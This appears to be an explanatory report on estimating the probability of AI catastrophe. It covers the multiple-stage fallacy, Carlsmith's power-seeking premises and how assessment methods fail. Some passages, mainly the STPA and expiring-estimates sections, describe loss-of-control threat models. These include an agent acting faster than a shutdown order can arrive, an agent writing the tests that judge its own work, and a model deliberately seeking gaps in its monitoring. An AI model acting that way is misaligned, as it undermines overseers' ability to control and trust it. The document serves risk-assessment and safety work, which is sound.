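*Fault trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when people saw it as two separate branches. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler gave a general explanation for such effects in 1994, which they called support theory. They proposed that people judge the description of an event, so a description that lists the ways it could happen brings more reasons to mind. If B and C are the only two ways that A can happen, and they cannot both happen, people's judgements tend to follow this pattern:

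judged P(A) ≤ judged P(B or C) ≤ judged P(B) + judged P(C)

The laws of probability make all three equal. An expert might give a 4% chance that "an AI system causes a million deaths", but 6% that it does so "through a weapon, a cyberattack or some other means". Asked about each of the three separately, the same expert might give figures that add up to 9%. (These numbers are invented.)

In the car experiments, adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches changed people's perceptions only slightly. The number of separate estimates people have to give may matter more than the amount of text in the diagram.

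*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many alternative routes to a catastrophe can push an estimate too high. Suppose ten independent routes each have a 3% chance of leading to catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 26%. If experts instead give each route a 10% chance, which may seem only slightly less reassuring, the combined chance is 65%.

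### The multiple-stage fallacy

Dividing a risk into a long chain of required steps can make the estimate too low. If each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 53%. At 70% each, it is 12%. An expert who estimates 80% for each step when 90% is correct will get 26%, about half the right answer.

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each, for a combined chance of 1.6%. Trump got through the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

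Yudkowsky's objection has three parts, and an assessor can check each separately.

**People do not fully take the earlier steps into account when they estimate the later ones.** For the last two stages, Silver was probably imagining the Trump of 2015 instead of a candidate who had already won the first four. According to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, the low starting estimate may have been reasonable, and the mistake was more likely in the figures for the last two stages. Changing their combined probability from 25% to 74%, and leaving the first four at 50% each, would have raised the original estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%.

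This mistake is hard to avoid even for people who know about it. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that people frozen after death are one day revived. One reader pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, a likely reason would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that somebody develops a way to revive people. An expert would have to think of that explanation before adjusting the estimates for later steps.

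**Some steps in a chain are not necessary for a catastrophe.** A chain that requires safety tests to miss a dangerous fault leaves out the case in which the tests find the fault and the company launches the model anyway.

**People avoid very high probabilities.** If each of six steps is split in two, an expert would have to give all twelve steps about 95% to keep the total at 53%. Someone who finds 95% overconfident and gives each step 90% will get a total of 28%. Yudkowsky adds that sceptics may be tempted to list more stages.

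The evidence for this last part is mixed. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. More than half of their answers had odds above 50 to 1. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. People this overconfident about each step would get an overall estimate that is too high. But choosing between two causes of death is different from forecasting a series of events, and the experiment does not show which mistake is more common in assessments of AI risk.

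Kaufman replied that his probabilities did depend on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He reasonably wanted more examples of how the method performs before anyone called it a fallacy. The chain rule is correct, so a critic has to show which figure is wrong or which route is missing. One surprising election also does not prove that a 2% forecast was bad, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

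### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report on power-seeking AI is a good test of the method because other people estimated probabilities for the same six premises. The report concerns systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research, make plans, and understand how power would help them carry out those plans. All six premises have to come true by 2070.

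Eli Lifland, a forecaster, gave his own figures in a review. The forecasting company Good Judgment also asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, to evaluate the premises. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. These figures are several years old and are useful here as evidence about the method, not as current forecasts.

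| Premise, assuming all the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Lifland | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 75% | 58% |
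| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 80% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | **5%** | **30%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith treated the 5% as a rough figure. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1% to 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had in mind. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

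He also discussed most of the multiple-stage objection himself. He accepted that a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false, for example if a company deployed a dangerous system by accident, and said he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. To see whether the number of premises mattered, he reduced them to three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. The product was again about 5%. But he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to make his answers consistent, so the agreement is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference.

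### The objections of Soares and Lifland

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares assigned probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95% to the premises in the three-premise version, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because he had not properly corrected for the multiple-stage fallacy and partly because some routes to catastrophe did not satisfy all three premises.

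The estimates differ by a factor of about 17 because Soares gives all three premises a higher probability than Carlsmith does. His figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for the probability that such systems will be possible in time, 2.7 times for safe ones being much harder to build, and almost five times for the dangerous ones causing an existential catastrophe. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how dangerous the systems would be and how people would handle them, rather than when they will arrive.

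Carlsmith explained his lower estimate mainly by saying that he gave more weight than Soares to favourable possibilities, such as safe systems turning out to be easy to build or society responding competently. Each possibility lowered the probability he gave to one premise, and together they lowered the total a great deal. He thinks the low total reflects real doubts about several steps, while Soares thinks some of those doubts come from a reluctance to assign probabilities as high as 95%. They can't settle this from the numbers alone, but they can argue about the evidence for each step.

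In reply to another critic, Carlsmith doubted that more than about half of the risk came from cases where one of his premises was false. Adding that much would double his total to about 10%, still far below 77%. By his estimate, then, the cases his premises leave out explain only a small part of the gap.

Lifland objected that the premises ask people to imagine how AI systems could take power. He thought this led them to consider whether a particular system would succeed, when safety requires that nobody anywhere deploys such a system. In a hypothetical case where 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 64%, which may seem absurdly high to someone picturing a single developer. Lifland suggested asking what would have to go right, much as a board-game player looks for a winning position.

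Carlsmith agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need to stop every developer from using such systems. But he thought a question about reaching a good future would be too broad, because it would include the misuse of safe AI, disappointing outcomes that weren't catastrophes, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even if only obvious catastrophes were considered, it was important to know which situations would be stable enough to prevent them.

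Carlsmith's general defence of the method was that a single estimate has its own bias, because the person making it can overlook how many things must go wrong. Someone who pictures an AI takeover may forget that the system must be built and deployed, and that people must fail to stop it. This is a good reason to compare a single estimate with the product of the separate probabilities, but it does not show that the product is more accurate.

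### Three answers from the superforecasters

Multiplying the superforecasters' figures for the six premises gives 0.2%, but their overall estimate for all six was 1%. They gave 6% on a differently worded question about losing control of AI. Carlsmith reports all three figures but does not explain why the first two differ.

Part of the explanation may be statistical. Each figure in the table is a median, the middle answer when the forecasts are put in order, and the median for one premise may come from a different person than the median for the next. Suppose three people estimate two steps:

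| | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Person B | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Person C | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9% |

Multiplying the medians for the two steps gives 1%, although the median of the three totals is 9%. Nobody has made a mistake.

The difference can also go the other way. In September 2022, before the superforecasters discussed the questions, their median estimates for the premises multiplied to about 0.9%, while their median overall estimate was 0.3%. By May 2023, after the discussion and with more people taking part, the product had fallen to 0.2% and the overall estimate had risen to 1%. An assessor who reported only one of these measures would miss that they moved in opposite directions.

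Some forecasters' estimates of the total risk also didn't match the product of their own premises. In the first round, one forecaster's probabilities for the six premises multiplied to about 0.4%, but they put the total risk at 15%. Another's multiplied to less than 0.01%, but they put the total at 5%. These forecasters may have been thinking of routes outside the six premises, found their own products too low, or misunderstood the question, and an assessor would need to ask them which.

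The 6% figure is the superforecasters' estimate of the chance that, if artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070, losing control of it will cause human extinction or drastically reduce humanity's future potential by 2200. The six premises instead allow for the possibility that the technology never arrives, and cover only the years to 2070. The superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, so their answers imply roughly a 2.4% chance that it arrives by then and leads to such a catastrophe by 2200. That is much closer to 1%, and the extra 130 years could account for the remaining difference. The contrast between 1% and 6% is therefore poor evidence that dividing the question lowered the estimate.

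The wording of the premises had other effects. The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that systems of the kind Carlsmith describes would be possible by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. The definitions differ, so both answers could be right, but Carlsmith questioned whether the difference justified such a large gap. He also considered the last premise, that a permanent loss of human power would be an existential catastrophe, to be largely a question of ethics. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates from 0.2% to 0.5% without changing what they expected to happen.

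### Whether dividing a question improves accuracy

Researchers who recommend dividing a hard question usually argue that people are better at several small judgements than at one large one. Scott Armstrong and colleagues reported in 1975 that the approach improved people's estimates. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong found that splitting a quantity into factors and multiplying them helped when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made other estimates less accurate.

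The probability of an AI catastrophe is uncertain and may be extreme, but these studies concerned quantities with known answers, for which one factor may be too high and another too low. If one estimate is 50% too high and another is a third too low, the errors cancel when the two are multiplied. The multiple-stage objection is that the errors in a chain all go in the same direction. If each of six probabilities is 10% too low, their product is 53% of what it should be.

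Recent evidence from forecasters is less direct. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, recalled that the top forecasters used such chains all the time. Another forecaster thought chains were useful in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate how often a dramatic first event, such as a border clash, leads to a war. These accounts are reasons to take the method seriously, but good forecasters might have done just as well without it. They also mostly predict whether events will happen within a few years, so they can learn from their mistakes, which nobody can yet do with estimates of an AI catastrophe.

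### Checking the effect of the division

Experts can estimate the total risk before they see the steps it is divided into, then compare that estimate with the product of their estimates for each step. Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether the two differed and in which direction. If an expert's direct estimate is 10% and the product is 2%, the assessor should ask which step's estimate seems too low or which route to catastrophe is missing, rather than average the two and hide the disagreement.

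To test whether the number of steps affects the estimate, one group can estimate a long chain of premises while another estimates a shorter version. Using separate groups prevents people from adjusting their second set of answers to match the first. For example, the superforecasters' estimates for the last three premises multiply to 0.5%. A second group could replace those premises with a single question: "If companies have strong reasons to build these systems, and safe ones are much harder to build, what is the chance of an existential catastrophe?" An answer of 5% would suggest that the number of steps had a large effect, although the assessor would first have to rule out a difference between the groups.

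The same approach works for a fault tree. One group estimates a single branch, such as "outsiders obtain the model", while another estimates the same branch split into "thieves copy the model" and "an employee leaks it". If the second group's total is much higher, the assessor can show both groups the full list and ask them to explain their estimates.

**Reverse the question.** Carlsmith rewrote his premises as ways to avoid a catastrophe. In the three-premise version, the systems might not become possible by 2070 (35%). If they did, safe ones might not be much harder to build (65%). If they were, the dangerous ones might still not cause a catastrophe (80%). The chance that at least one of these holds is:

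0.35 + (0.65 × 0.65) + (0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80) = 0.95

An expert who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe should, to be consistent, give a 95% chance of avoiding one. If the expert says 80% instead, 15 percentage points are unexplained. Researchers can put each question to different experts so that nobody simply subtracts the first answer from 100.

If the checks still give different totals after the experts have discussed them, the assessor should report each total with the exact question that produced it. If a company accepts a risk of at most 2%, and one version of the question gives an estimate of 1% while another gives 6%, the company still can't tell whether the risk is acceptable.

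## What an assessment of separate sources leaves out

An assessor can estimate every source on a list correctly and still get the total risk wrong. The list may be incomplete, and some accidents happen even when every part of a system works as its designers intended. Other harms build up too slowly to stand out in any single assessment. Estimates also go out of date, and the argument that combines them may contain a mistake.

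### Missing sources and lower bounds

Nobody can list every route to an AI catastrophe. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where participants suggested that many current methods therefore give only a lower bound on the risk, and that the true risk may be much higher. There is no objective test of whether a set of scenarios is large enough. Even in cybersecurity, which has well-established catalogues of attacks, the scenarios cover only part of the risk.

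A lower bound is not enough to show that a company is within its limit. If the limit is 1% and the routes on the assessor's list add up to 0.8%, one missing route with a 0.3% chance could put the company over the limit without anybody knowing.

Missing routes matter less when a company is choosing between safety measures. If better monitoring would cut the 0.8% to 0.4%, and stricter checks on customers would cut it to 0.7%, monitoring is probably the better choice. Jackson and colleagues say that lower bounds may be good enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a limit may require cautious assumptions and upper bounds. But the comparison can be wrong if one measure reduces the risk from missing routes more than the other does. For example, delaying a launch might have little effect on any listed route but prevent several that nobody has thought of, so the assessment would rank it too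 low.

An assessor can use past surprises to estimate roughly how large the entry for unidentified sources should be. If 4 of the last 20 incidents did not fit anywhere on the list in use at the time, the list might cover about 80% of the risk, and the assessor could raise a total of 0.8% from the listed sources to 1%. This estimate is rough because catastrophes may have different sources from small incidents. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample margin for dangers that nobody can foresee.

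### Accidents without a broken part

Accidents can also come from the way parts interact, even when each fault is trivial or no part is faulty. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow traced such accidents to two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that a part can affect many others in ways operators do not expect or cannot see. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly affects the next, leaving little time to step in. Perrow called accidents in systems with both properties "normal" because he thought they were inevitable, even if rare.

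A company whose AI agents write, test and release code within minutes would have both properties. Adding safeguards does not always help as much as expected, because each one makes the system more complex and may make people less careful. Perrow thought that society should abandon the most dangerous systems of this kind. Critics consider this too pessimistic, and point out that air traffic control is complex and fast but has very few accidents. Perrow's theory also suggests a less drastic solution: loosening the coupling. An AI company could do this by waiting between approving an agent's code and running it.

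Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to search for accidents like these. Analysts use it to identify how the people and machines meant to keep a system safe could lose control of it, whether or not anything breaks, whereas they use a fault tree to identify which parts could fail.

### STPA applied to an AI coding agent

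Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, apply STPA to an imaginary AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. They based the company on public documents and assumed that it already had reasonable safeguards, including automated monitoring and human review of code. The analysis has five steps:

1. **List the losses.** These are outcomes the company cannot accept. The two most relevant here are losing secret information and losing human control over the company's code or infrastructure.
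2. **Identify the hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss if conditions are bad. One of the eight hazards in the analysis is that the safeguards do not match what the model can actually do. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint: the safeguards must always match the model. If they fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model.
3. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. A safety and security team oversees the engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both can change the code.
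4. **Look for unsafe commands.** For each command, the analysts ask what would happen if nobody gave it, if somebody gave it in the wrong situation, if it came too early or too late, or if it lasted too long or stopped too soon. One unsafe command is an order to shut down the agent that arrives after the agent has already produced something harmful.
5. **Explain how this could happen.** The safety team might recognise the danger, but have to wait for approval before it can act. Or the warning might sit in a queue before it reaches the team.

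Suppose the monitoring system takes 30 minutes to raise an alarm, approval takes another 20, and the agent needs 40 minutes to cause serious damage. The order to stop then comes ten minutes too late. The monitoring, the staff and the shutdown command all worked as intended, so repeated tests of the command would not reveal the problem.

Speed makes this kind of problem harder to fix. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that commands with the wrong timing or duration could be especially difficult to prevent, because an AI system may act much faster than the people controlling it. Carlucci and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI had described reviewing their agents' work after a session ended. A warning could therefore arrive after the company had added the agent's code to its systems. Making the agent wait for the review would solve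 this but slow the work.

Once somebody has thought of a late shutdown, an assessor can put it in a fault tree and estimate its probability like any other event. STPA is therefore mainly a way to find sources and does not produce an estimate of total risk. Carlucci and colleagues do not even rank their findings, because ranking would require data on incidents and daily operations that companies do not publish. They also say that another team could reasonably draw a different control structure and find different hazards.

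A related method revealed gaps in companies' published safety rules. The rules gave a named role the power to expand a model's use temporarily before an audit, but gave no named role the power to reduce it. The rules also did not specify who could pause a model or who was responsible for reporting incidents. Companies may have settled these questions internally, but an outside assessor who assumes that someone will order a pause cannot check who that is.

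### Whether STPA finds more causes

According to Koessler and Schuett, the inventors of STPA claim that it finds more causes of accidents than other techniques, while others think it may only find different ones. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a part-by-part review of how a system could fail. Twenty-one students applied the techniques to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA produced more distinct safety requirements but took longer. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to use.

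The experiment partly supports the inventors' claim, but the participants were students, and a longer list of requirements does not necessarily prevent more accidents. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe a comparison by Leveson and colleagues, who applied STPA to an aircraft's wheel brakes and found hazards that the aviation industry's standard process had missed, particularly ones involving software, human behaviour and operations. An independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

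Other studies found less of a difference. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision, and got similar results. *A novel STPA approach to software safety and security* describes two studies in which researchers judged STPA the best method for covering the main hazards of autonomous ships. In a study of mobile robots, researchers also preferred STPA to bow tie analysis, which maps the causes and consequences of an event and the safeguards against them, but recommended using both.

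The evidence justifies using STPA alongside a fault tree, but not instead of one. These studies concern vehicles, ships and robots, so they do not show how much STPA would add for an AI company. Koessler and Schuett suggest starting with the simpler bow tie analysis and saving STPA for complicated problems, because STPA takes a long time to learn and apply.

### AI models without separable parts

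Engineers can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its generators, transformers and cables. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that this approach works poorly inside a modern AI model. Such a model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast number of values set during training. It does not divide easily into parts with known failure rates, and further training or a new release can change how it behaves. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the problem to assessing a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

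An assessor can still treat the whole model as one part of a fault tree and measure how often it misbehaves, with the monitoring, access controls and staff around it as separate parts. This is reasonable, but testing a model from the outside gives limited evidence about rare failures. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests.

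An assessment's result applies only to the version of the model that was tested and to conditions like those in the tests. Assessors rarely understand a model well enough to predict its behavior in other conditions, the way an engineer who knows why a steel cable breaks can predict its strength under a load that nobody has tried. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

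### Small harms that add up

Many assessments focus on a single disastrous event. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with an accumulative one. In a decisive catastrophe, a very powerful AI system suddenly causes human extinction or permanent ruin. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. Researchers often treat these smaller harms as social or ethical problems, separate from existential risk.

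Small harms can each look tolerable if assessors study them separately. Suppose a major power failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a country to collapse, and each of five AI-related harms would double that chance. An assessor who considers one harm at a time will find that each adds only 1 in 1,000. Adding all five increases to the original risk gives 6 in 1,000. But if all five harms occur together, the chance doubles five times and reaches 32 in 1,000, even though each separate assessment is correct for a country without the other four harms.

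Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* that much of the risk of global catastrophe in general comes from dangers and weaknesses that develop within the world's connected economic, social and political systems. Early research often treated the risk of an asteroid impact, for example, as if it depended only on the asteroid, and neglected how well society would cope.

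The accumulative view depends on harms building up faster than people can repair them. If the country in the example recovered from each harm before the next one arrived, the chance of collapse would never rise above 2 in 1,000. Kasirzadeh does not try to establish how much damage a society can take. An assessor can still include accumulation by adding a source such as "by 2030, the government can no longer restore power within a week" and estimating how each harm affects it. The estimate will be uncertain, but leaving the source out would mean assuming that society stays as strong as it is now.

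The same thing can happen inside a company. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might grant more and more exceptions to an AI agent's restrictions, switch off alerts that never catch anything, and keep the same number of reviewers while the agent writes more code. Each decision may be sensible, but they all weaken the safeguards and often share causes, such as pressure to work faster. The agent may also write many of the tests and documents that reviewers later use to judge its work. If it has a consistent blind spot, the tests will gradually come to share it.

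Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of this happens in practice. A company could find out by tracking the number and age of its exceptions, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the time between an alert and a response. These figures could show a decline that a one-off inspection would miss, because every safeguard would still formally be in place.

### Estimates that expire

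People respond to safeguards, so an estimate may be wrong soon after a company acts on it. Suppose attackers can try to steal a model by two methods, one that works 10% of the time and one that works 5% of the time. They make 100 attempts a year and always use the first method, so about 10 succeed. The company then cuts the first method's success rate to 1%. An assessor who assumes the attackers will keep using that method predicts one theft a year, but if they switch to the second, there will be about five.

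Jackson and colleagues report that most current risk models describe a likely attack against an unchanging set of defences at a single moment. But attackers and defenders may respond to each other several times during one attack, and both change their methods from month to month. An outdated estimate can also be too high, for example if companies have since fixed the software flaws that attackers were using.

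Assessors could add these responses to the model, or use a simulation in which attackers and defenders make their own decisions. Both options require many more uncertain estimates. Updating a simple model frequently is often more practical, although workshop participants doubted that the field had enough people and money to keep up with AI. The baseline may also become harder to update, because once most attackers use AI in some way, few recent cases will show what they could do without it.

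AI systems can also change suddenly. When a company replaces its model, the monitoring may still be set up for the old one. Carlucci and colleagues point out that this can create a gap overnight, particularly if staff start using the new model before testing is complete. It therefore makes sense to state in advance which events will invalidate an estimate, such as a new model, tool or type of attack. A fixed expiry date is also useful, because people may not notice gradual changes.

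If a model deliberately looks for gaps in its monitoring, a measured miss rate could be out of date as soon as the model finds a gap. Tests in which skilled people or AI systems repeatedly look for such gaps give a better estimate of that rate than a fixed set of planted violations. But a stronger model may find gaps that the testers missed.

### Mistakes in the argument

An estimate can also be wrong because of a mistake in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report gives a catastrophe a one-in-a-billion chance, this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. To get the overall probability, they use this formula, in which X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound:

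P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a company's assessor estimates that the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, and if it is, the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000:

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

The overall risk is about 11 in a million, of which about 10 come from the possibility of a mistake. Reducing the original estimate to one in a billion would therefore make little difference, and the company would do better to have somebody check the argument.

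The mistake may be in the theory, the model or the calculation. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, far too young, because physicists did not yet know about heat from radioactivity. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft on its way to Mars because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

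Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. The rate of serious mistakes is probably higher, since many never lead to a retraction. Longer arguments are also more likely to contain a mistake. If each of 30 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one is about 0.3%.

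A safety assessment for an American particle accelerator contained such a mistake. Physicists had argued that the accelerator would not destroy the Earth because natural collisions in space had not destroyed it, the Moon or visible stars. Five years after the machine started running, two researchers noticed a flaw that the experts had missed. People can only observe a world that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The researchers' corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so the machine was probably safe all along.

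A mistake could make the original estimate too high or too low, but an estimate of one in a million can be too low by much more than it can be too high. The same correction hardly affects larger estimates. With a 1% chance of a mistake and a 1 in 1,000 risk if there is one, an estimate of 5% becomes 4.95%. The formula therefore matters most when someone claims that an AI risk is negligible.

The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong, as Ord and colleagues admit. A critic could make almost any activity look dangerous by choosing a high figure. But the company has to choose a figure too, because ignoring the possibility of a mistake amounts to setting this risk to zero. For AI, a 1% chance of a mistake may be optimistic. If the chance is 10% and the risk in that case is 1%, an estimate of 1 in a million rises to about 1 in 1,000.

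A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. Suppose the company argues that its model is not capable enough to escape, and separately that its security would stop a more capable model. If each argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. If the risk when both are wrong is still 1 in 1,000, the total risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. This works only if the arguments do not rely on the same tests or assumptions.

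Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations, and setting up one team to estimate the risk and another to argue that it is higher.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear power provides a rare chance to compare this kind of estimate with what happened. By March 2011, commercial reactors worldwide had run for a combined 14,500 years or so. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year implies about 0.7 meltdowns over that time. Three major accidents, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, had destroyed the cores of five reactors.

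Counting accidents gives a rate of about 1 in 4,800 per reactor per year, four times the study's estimate. Counting the reactors in those accidents gives about 1 in 2,900, seven times the estimate. If the study's estimate had been right for every reactor, and accidents had been independent, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

Critics can reasonably conclude that the figure was too low for the world's reactors as a whole, but the study covered only American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. American commercial plants of the relevant type have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, with one meltdown. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would be about 22%, so the American record does not refute the study's estimate, though one meltdown is too few to confirm such a low rate.

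The study's strengths and weaknesses are clearer from the accidents than from its totals. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, reduced the emergency cooling. The study had identified small leaks and human error as important while regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks, so its list of sources was useful even if its total was inaccurate. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators. A fault tree that treated the two failures as independent would have made losing both power sources look extremely unlikely.

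In 1978, a review panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low. The panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but still supported the method. This judgement seems fair. The reactor team had failure data for pumps and valves, and its estimate may still have been several times too low. AI assessors have much less data, so they should expect larger errors.

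AI companies can also learn from how nuclear engineers check their risk estimates between major accidents. In 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a programme to analyse events that could have led to a meltdown if something else had gone wrong. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller, more common disasters. For example, if a company's risk model predicts two serious monitoring failures a year and staff find fifteen, something in the model is wrong. Jackson and colleagues report that near misses are not well documented for AI, so companies would first have to record them consistently.
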